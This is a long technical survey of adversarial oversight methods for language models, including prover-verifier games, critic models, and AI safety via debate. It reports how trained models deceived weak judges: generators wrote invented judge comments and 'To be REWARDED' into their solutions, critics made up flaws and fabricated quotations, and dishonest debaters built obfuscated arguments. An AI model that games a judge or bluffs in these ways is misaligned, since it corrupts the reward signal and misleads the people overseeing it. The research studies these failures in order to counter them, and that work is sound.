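Kirchner and colleagues prove that a prover-verifier game reaches its equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. At equilibrium, the verifier commits to its rule first, the prover gives its best response, and neither can gain by changing. The proof assumes that the verifier could, in principle, classify every solution correctly, which a small language model can't do.

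*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) calls a system valid if, on every input, its chance of rejecting a true claim and its chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. The paper shows that once the verifier can make errors, a system can be an equilibrium of the 2021 game without being valid, or valid without being an equilibrium.

Training minimises average error, but soundness has to hold for every input. If one kind of problem makes up 1 percent of the training set, a verifier that accepts every answer to those problems adds little to its average error, but a sneaky generator can fool it on every one of them. A developer who reports only the verifier's average accuracy would miss this.

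Sending only one message also limits the game. If the verifier may never accept a false claim, the game can settle only problems in NP, the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If the verifier can ask questions and is allowed a small chance of error, the game can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and that most researchers believe is much larger. For example, to check whether two networks have the same structure, the verifier can pick a random point in one and ask for the matching point in the other. A generator making a false claim can't prepare for the question, because the verifier picks the point at random.

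Hammond and Adam-Day tested this on Python programs, using GPT-4o as the generator and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. They had GPT-4o-mini plant subtle bugs in half of a set of human-written solutions, typically by changing about seven characters, and ran tests to confirm that the bugs broke the programs. In the two designs that let the verifier question the generator, the verifier was about 11 percent more accurate than one trained alone. But the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate when part of the training data contained true labels instead of its own guesses, so some of the advantage of questioning may have come from a badly trained baseline.

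### Critics that invent faults

Rewarding objections can encourage false ones, and some critics have won debates with spurious objections. A critic can also learn to invent faults when its verdicts are right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. Their verifier doubles as a critic, since it lists a proof's faults before giving a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a minor flaw or 0 for a fatal one. Its reward was

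$$1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is an expert's. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step divides by zero. A verifier that overlooks this, makes up an error in the fifth step and gives the proof 0 earns the full reward. That is bullshit from the critic, and a generator that tried to fix the fifth step would learn nothing.

The remedy is a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learnt to predict their grades. Training then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the verifier could get no reward for a correct score with made-up reasons. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier provided these quality figures, so they partly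 show that the verifier had learnt to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly.

Shao and colleagues argue that checking an objection is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. This is plausible for proofs, where an objection points to a particular step. Automated checking allowed them to stop using human labels in the last two rounds of training. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses and the meta-verifier voted on every reported fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no objection held up, the proof received 1, so the system labelled a flawed proof as correct when every analysis had missed its errors. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figure.

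The generator's reward also discourages bluffing. The generator has to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and it earns

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1-|s'-s|\right)m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a generator that called it perfect earns 0, while one that accurately described what went wrong earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Admitting failure pays only if the verifier would have caught the flaw, however. When it misses the flaw, the bluff can earn the full 1.

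The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's assessments. The model needed a great deal of computation to achieve them, with 64 separate verification attempts for each candidate proof.

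### Useful objections without an answer key

A complaint that an essay lacks focus can't be checked by looking something up. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a critic that, unlike the one in RLAC, is rewarded for helping the generator improve its response. The generator writes a response, the critic writes four alternative critiques, and the generator revises the response once for each. A frozen judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads each sequence of response, critique and revision, and scores it from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. The critic trains on these scores, and the generator trains to prefer its successful revisions to its first attempts. The two take turns training for three rounds.

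The score addresses a real problem of credit. A capable generator may improve its text while ignoring a useless critique, and a weak one may fail to carry out good advice. On WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, an 8-billion-parameter generator started at 72.33 points. These are its scores after training:

| How the critic trained | Generator's score |
|---|---|
| No training (gpt-oss-120B as critic) | 75.41 |
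| Rewarded only for how good the critique looked | 75.18 |
| Rewarded only for a better revision | 75.63 |
| Rewarded for the whole sequence | 75.96 |
| The same, with critic and generator taking turns | 76.72 |

Most of the gain came from having any critic at all, and the new reward added only a fraction of a point over the alternatives. The content of the critiques still mattered. Before the generator was trained, revising with the right critique raised its score by 2.78 points, compared with 0.55 for a critique meant for another text and 0.97 for no critique. Three students compared responses to 50 prompts. The majority preferred the version with turn-taking 36 times and the version without it 5 times, with 8 ties.

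But gpt-oss-120B still judges whether a weakness is "real". Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the revisions again, and it picked the same best critique for 89.5 percent of prompts. That makes it less likely that the results reflect a quirk of one judge, but it doesn't rule out a flaw that both models share. The judge is also instructed to check whether the revision is faithful to the user's request, which is different from being faithful to the facts. If a critic complains that a report lacks concrete figures and the generator invents some, the critique may look valid, and the generator will have followed it and made the report appear more concrete.

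The tests on research reports are only mildly reassuring. After training, the reports covered 76.1 percent of the reference key points, up from 71.9, and contradicted 1.03 percent, down from 1.15. But an invented figure that the key points don't mention would change neither number.

### What each design needs and what it misses

| Design | What the developer supplies | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
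| RLAC | A validator, such as a Wikipedia lookup or a reference program | Vague statements, and claims the validator has no record of |
| Prover-verifier game | An answer key for every training problem | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Separate translator | An answer key and a trained solver | The solver's mistakes, clearly explained |
| Questioning about code | Programs with planted bugs, and tests to confirm them | Bugs unlike the planted ones |
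| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores for proofs and for objections | Errors that every verification attempt misses |
| Co-evolving critics | A model as judge | Inventions that make the text look better |

None of these would work unchanged on the grant abstracts that Reinforced Adversarial Learning produced. A critic like RLAC's could pick out the claim that a treatment had already worked in mice, but Wikipedia has no record of one laboratory's unpublished results. The validator would then need a rule for claims it can't find there. Rejecting them would penalise honest applicants, but accepting them would reward made-up results.

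Checking claims would not stop an applicant or a generator from writing an abstract that reports the one experiment that worked and leaves out the four that failed. Every claim in that abstract would pass the check. RLAC's critic can't flag the omission, because it has to name the sentence that contains the false claim.

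## Debate before a weaker judge: the rules and the theory

In a debate, the critic can raise any objection, and the judge decides how much it matters. The critic doesn't have to name a false sentence, so it can object that a grant abstract leaves out four failed experiments. But nobody looks anything up, so the developer needs some other reason to expect the judge to favor the truth.

### The 2018 proposal

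Irving and colleagues designed debate for questions so hard that people can't tell whether an answer is right, even after hearing an explanation. The basic game works like this:

1. Two debaters, which can be copies of the same model, receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most useful true information.
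5. Training makes each debater more likely to win.

Suppose two debaters are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here might choose it. The debater for Alaska then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the debater for Bali replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice. If the debater for Alaska switched to Hawaii halfway through, it would lose, because it would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

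The debate is meant to train the model to give better answers at step 2. After training, the model can answer without a debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise keep only the generator's first answer and discard everything the critic wrote.

The generator earns its share of the judge's votes, $r$, and the critic earns $1 - r$, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but rejected the idea because there is no independent measure of honesty, so two debaters could tell the same lie and both be rewarded.

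If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training might still fail to settle on that strategy. Once both debaters were honest, they could forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and one could start winning by lying again.

Debate also needs evidence the judge can see. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown. The judge has the same problem with the invented mouse studies in the grant abstracts.

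### Narrowing a lie down to one number

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how a debate can expose a lie that the judge couldn't have found alone. In a small version, the generator claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Whenever the critic disputes a count, the generator has to split it into counts for the two halves of the range.

| Range in dispute | Generator's count | Generator's split | Critic disputes |
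|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each split adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5. With a billion numbers, the debate would need about 30 splits, and the judge would still test only one number. If the generator had told the truth, every count would have been right, and the critic would have ended up disputing a correct statement about a single number.

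### What a limited judge can settle

To find out how far this approach can go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time can't grow faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve on its own form the class P. If a model may show it a proposed solution to check, it can also settle problems in NP.

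Adding a critic lets the program decide whether any proposal can survive every objection. A third turn lets it decide whether any proposal has a good reply to each objection. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, the program can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is one of them, since a program can test the numbers one at a time and remember only the running total.

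The board game Go shows why this works. Whether an opening move wins depends on a vast number of possible continuations, but if two perfect players continue from that move, a novice can learn the answer by counting the score at the end. The loser would have played a winning reply if it had one at any point, so the novice doesn't need to examine the other games the players could have played.

The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

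Unlimited computing power is the most troublesome assumption. In the prime-counting debate, the critic had to know which half of the range contained the false count. A critic that couldn't count the primes would have to guess. If only one number in a billion were wrong, the critic would need to guess right 30 times in a row to find it, which would happen in about one in a billion debates.

### Flaws that neither side can find

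After running debates between people, Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020) how a dishonest debater can exploit this weakness. The debater builds a long argument that both sides know contains a mistake, though neither knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose a number is the product of two different, very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The generator claims that the number is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges, and states for each range that it contains no factor. The critic can conclude from the quick test that one of these ten statements is false, but to identify which one, it would have to make progress on finding the factor.

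Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because an honest debater could explain why testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. They also give a general way to defend a false claim F: pick a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. Each can be split again. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of which is false, so a random check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

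When a long argument contains a mistake that an honest critic can't locate, the critic can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. The judge sees much the same exchange in both cases, and almost any step it checks will be true. It would therefore accept false claims if it trusted long arguments and reject true ones if it distrusted them.

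This undermines the hope that debate could settle everything in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much more limited class, MA. Roughly, these are conclusions whose whole argument is short enough for a debater to write out and a checker to verify with a small chance of error.

One response is to make the debater write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) proves that an honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. In the simplest version, described in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the generator writes down every step, the critic points to one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This saves the judge time, but the generator still has to write everything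 out. An argument that a person could follow might be impossibly long, even if the model reached its answer through a shortcut it learnt in training. If the generator is allowed to skip steps and expand them only when challenged, obfuscated arguments become possible again.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the critic to find the flaw. The critic becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The generator, which they call the prover, has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong:

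1. The generator answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. The generator earns a small reward if its answer matches a random draw from that probability.
2. The generator says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
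4. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims to treat as true, and the rules work out whether the main claim would follow. The generator gains if the result departs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
5. The generator picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true. The generator's last and largest gain or loss depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that verdict, and in which direction.

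Consider the false claim about the large number again. The estimator knows that the number isn't prime, so it gives the claim a probability of 0. It also says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be the one, so each has a 90 percent chance of being clear. Suppose that the judge can check a single range. The generator picks one and says that 90 percent is too low. Nine times out of ten the range is clear and the generator gains 0.1. One time in ten it contains the factor and the generator loses 0.9. On average it gains

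$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

In the older game, the critic had to name the faulty range and would have missed it nine times out of ten. In this game, lying earns no reward, even though neither side finds the factor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in this game, if an honest generator can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable, it is guaranteed a minimum average reward however the estimator behaves. They also prove that for any generator there is an estimator, with limited extra computation, that keeps the reward for wrong answers close to zero. The second result doesn't need stability, so it also covers obfuscated arguments.

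### Why some true arguments lose

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, it is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong.

Suppose the generator says most of 12 studies found a drug effective, when 8 of them did. To deny this, an estimator must treat at least 2 of the 8 as wrong. Even if it spreads its doubt evenly, it must give each of the 8 a 25 percent chance of being wrong. In this example, where $\rho$ is 4, the generator can pick any of the 8 and gain from that error.

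If the generator instead gives a correct proof with 12 steps, all of which must hold, the estimator can deny the conclusion by supposing that just one step is wrong and giving each step only about an 8 percent chance of being that one. The generator then has a third as much to gain as it did with the studies, and $\rho$ is 12. The difference grows quickly when subclaims have subclaims of their own, because the honest generator's minimum reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for an argument with $d$ levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the studies and 1/20,736 for the proof.

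If the developer sets the rules for stable arguments, the game may reject a correct proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error. They suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Debate would suit a review of the medical literature better than an argument that fails if any single step is wrong.

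The result also has limits for someone who wants to train models with it. The bound on the estimator's effort includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is more than a billion for ten subclaims. The proof builds the estimator from the correct answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one. The result also concerns average rewards, so the judge can still be wrong in a particular debate. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, which a version from July 2026 corrects. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the game and reported a mismatch between its theoretical incentives and what happened in practice.

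### Choosing the rules

**Assigned or chosen sides.** In the 2018 game, debaters choose which answer to defend, so neither has to lie. Assigning sides makes it easy to test whether honesty wins, but it also trains one debater to defend a false answer whenever the other has the true one. Irving and colleagues would also let a debater win by saying it doesn't know, as long as it can defend the claim that the question is too hard to answer. Otherwise, debate would reward confident guesses over honest admissions of ignorance.

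Two debaters that both know the answer will often propose the same thing, which leaves them little to argue about except details. If one debater proposes and the other criticizes, they always disagree. But a critic that earns $1 - r$ is in effect assigned to argue against the proposal, since it gains only when the judge rejects it.

A critic that speaks last can make a false accusation that nobody answers. Kenton and colleagues add that the critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. Their longer version gives the generator a rebuttal, but then nobody can answer a false statement in the rebuttal. Irving and colleagues suggest having both sides speak at once, running a second debate with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go.

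If only the final win counts, a losing debater risks little by making a wild claim. Graded scores make such claims less attractive. Scoring probabilities needs particular care, as Barnes and Christiano show with a claim that is 98 percent likely to be true. If one debater honestly says 98 percent and the other says 99.99 percent, a judge who rewards whoever was closer will favour the exaggeration 98 times out of 100. A logarithmic score favours the honest debater instead. It adds up the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to what actually happened. The honest debater averages about −0.10 and the exaggerator about −0.18, because the exaggerator is penalised heavily in the rare cases when the claim is false.

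Barnes and Christiano also added rules against evasive and misleading debaters. One lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, so the opponent can't later change what it meant by an ambiguous statement. Another has every round include a question about which answer the evidence supports overall. A debater can use that question to challenge a misleading impression even when every statement behind the impression is true, as with the abstract that leaves out the failed experiments.

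### Why the critic attacks correct answers

Suppose eight votes decide each debate. The critic wins two votes with a made-up objection to a correct solution and six with a real objection to a wrong one. If the critic instead agrees with the solution, the judge accepts a correct one unanimously and a wrong one by six votes to two. The table compares the critic's usual reward with one based on the share of votes that are correct.

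| Solution | What the critic does | Generator's votes | Critic earns 1 − *r* | Critic earns the share of correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agrees | 8 of 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | Makes up a flaw | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Agrees | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Points out the flaw | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the usual reward, a critic always gets more reward for attacking than for agreeing. Telling the critic to be fair doesn't change that. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but training in effect taught them to bullshit by attacking anyway.

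Rewarding correct votes would fix the incentive, but it requires an answer key. Another option is to let the critic concede for a fixed reward, such as 0.5. It would then concede the correct solution in the table and attack the wrong one. But the critic would also concede a wrong solution if the flaw were so subtle that it expected to win only three votes out of eight, or 0.375. Those are the cases where the judge most needs help. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, allowing draws worked no better than having no critic.

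A dishonest critic can still be useful, because the generator learns from the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong solutions. If the judge votes the same way without a critic as it does when the critic agrees, a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.75, a difference of 0.25. With a critic that attacks every solution, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, and the difference doubles to 0.5. Kenton and colleagues compare their critic to a defence attorney, who has to make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. But if the critic becomes persuasive enough to win six votes against every solution, correct and wrong solutions both get 0.25, and training no longer favours correct ones.

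## What happened when debaters were trained

Experiments in 2024 found that debate helped judges when the debaters had evidence the judge couldn't see, and gave mixed results otherwise. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue over questions about stories the judge hadn't read. The models could quote the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text. Model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time and people 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without a debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody replies, on all nine tasks they tried. But debate clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters had a hidden text.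 Neither study trained its debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained theirs in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, again using hidden stories, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. The judge did almost as well (75 percent, compared with 77) when two models argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments, so rebuttal seems to have contributed little.

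These experiments measured how well a judge chose between two ready-made answers. They did not measure whether a generator's own answers improve with training, which a developer training one needs to know.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with the generator, critic and frozen judge described earlier. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both the generator and the critic, with a different prompt for each role, so every update changed both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The judge could solve about two thirds of them by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

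Both debaters reasoned privately before writing. The critic saw only the finished solution, and the judge read the solution and the critique before casting its eight votes. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model on the judge's votes without a critic and, separately, on an answer checker's results without a judge.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
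|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | 1 |

Using a judge instead of an answer checker cost 4.67 points of peak accuracy, and adding the critic recovered 2.11 of them:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The 45 percent figure is rough because it depends on a single run with the answer checker. If that run had peaked one point higher, the share would be 37 percent, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57 percent. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 percent, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

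Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the generator's accuracy fell after the peak while its reward kept rising, whereas training with a critic kept accuracy close to its peak for many more steps.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when its verdicts are all right and 0 when they are unrelated to the truth:

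$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. Suppose a generator solves 70 of 100 problems. If the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 9 of the wrong ones, the average reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. If the generator then learns to sound more convincing but still solves only 70 problems, and the judge accepts 68 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.92 and the MCC falls to 0.29. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

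### What the generator learnt

Without a critic, the generator learnt to write the judge's verdict into its solutions. About 30 percent of the way through training, roughly nine in ten solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or an opponent, and later almost all did. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters in order to a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always come next. But letter 9 might already be done, or might arrive later in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities for letter 9, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters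 gives 704 orders. The real judge accepted the generator's solution, which included remarks from a critic saying that the logic was sound, although this run had no critic. The solution also included an invented judge's comment that the problem was an easy win, and near the end it repeated "To be REWARDED."

Generators trained against a critic didn't develop these habits, although they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often pointed out steps the generator had skipped. In one debate, the generator found the minimum of an expression by assuming a certain value was possible. The critic replied in a few sentences that, with this value, an equation would have one real root, but the problem required three. The objection was correct, and the judge rejected the solution.

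At other times the critic quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles occasionally won it a few votes but rarely a majority.

Kenton and colleagues also told some generators to deceive the judge with a wrong final answer. Training largely removed the effect of this instruction, and these generators reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. This is mildly reassuring, but they did not test generators that had learned to deceive in earlier training, and such a habit is much harder to override than a prompt.

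### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words so that it would depend more on the debate. Without a critic, the generator quickly learnt to exploit this weakened judge. A critique slowed the exploitation, and a rebuttal from the generator slowed it further. Training against the weakened judge with both a critique and a rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training against the standard judge with only a critique. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge.

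The arguments were poor. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied in capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal. By the end, both debaters were bullshitting, but the solutions, which are the only part a user would see, had improved.

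A more knowledgeable critic might not have helped much. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained the critic with an answer key. The critic became good at labelling solutions as right or wrong when that was its only task, but improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from.

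### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The judge favored longer critiques, so the critic could win more easily by writing more than by finding errors. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

To fix this, they capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, but the generator's accuracy did not fall. Khan and colleagues had also limited each debater to 150 words per argument, partly because their model judges favoured longer arguments.

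Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the developer restricts the players. A word limit is one such restriction, but it can prevent a critic from fully explaining a real error, since some take more than 150 words to explain. A critic limited to 100 words has less room to overwhelm the judge with made-up flaws, but it still has the same incentive to make them up.

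### An experiment in which the critic beat the judge

In a similar experiment by another team in 2026, the critic did learn to exploit the judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both debaters, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The questions were the harder ones from MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. In the longer version of the game, the generator proposed a solution, the critic attacked it, the generator replied, and the critic made a final statement.

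The generator's accuracy rose, ending between the accuracies of a run without a critic and a run with an answer checker. But after about 50 training steps, the judge began to agree with the answer key much less often, mainly because it was rejecting more correct solutions. The critic had learnt to object harshly where there was no real flaw. It would call a correct solution incomplete and say it didn't deserve to be called a proof. In the longer game, it also learnt to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final statement, when the generator could no longer reply. A stronger judge was fooled in the same way, but more slowly and less often.

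The generator could still improve because training needs only a difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong solutions, as the payoff analysis showed.

Kenton and colleagues point to the choice of problems to explain why the judge held up in one experiment and not in the other. Qwen had nearly mastered MATH before training began, so the other team had to limit each of Qwen's responses to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so much of what it learns comes from attacking correct work.

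Letting the critic speak last probably made things worse, since it could save its accusation for the end. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main experiment. The difference in length is a more likely explanation. A critic with 768 tokens can write several hundred words, and Google DeepMind's critics overwhelmed the judge when they had no limit. The judges also differed in ability, and nobody has changed these settings one at a time.

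The other team's published results come from one run of each design, with a single random seed. The team also says it spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. The spurious critiques are better established than the gain in accuracy, because they appeared with both judges and resemble what Google DeepMind saw.

### Selecting answers instead of training

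Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated their effect by having a model write many solutions and selecting the ones that did best with a judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500.

In best-of-$n$ selection, one draws $n$ solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If $r$ is a solution's rank among all $N$, with $r=N$ for the best, its chance of selection is

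$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2 percent chance of being selected when $n$ is 1 and a 33 percent chance when $n$ is 20. Raising $n$ therefore works like training harder against the judge. The same method can select the critiques that hurt the solution most.

Arcadia Alignment tried this on 28 questions from three sets: programming problems (LiveCodeBench), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs in Lean (miniF2F). Without a critic, stronger selection made the programming answers less accurate even as the judge scored them higher, but it improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved it further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

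Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference. A prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one, which casts doubt on the need for adversarial training, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that using frozen critics worked as well as or worse than having no critic.

The results may conflict because the methods differ. Selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes, while training can gradually develop a trick the model would almost never have produced at the start. A frozen critic can't learn about such a trick. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't reveal a phrase that fools the judge on every question. I give more weight to the training runs, but neither result is conclusive.

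### When a critic helps an untrained judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critique makes a judge's verdicts more accurate. They didn't train any of the models. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and defended its solution. In one condition, a critic then decided whether to agree or disagree, and in the other there was no reply. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

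| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked the claims, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
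| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. The last column, based on a review of the judge's correct verdicts, shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the debaters had said.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings that failed, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic responded. Because only two pairings failed and neither met either condition, the experiment can't show whether meeting just one would have been enough.

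Where the critic helped, it did so mostly by keeping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. Reducing false positives is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer directly rewards it. The critics may have been fairer than those in the training experiments because they were free to agree and had never been rewarded for winning.

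Seeing the rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict, which stayed the same in 94 to 99 percent of cases.

### People and models as judges

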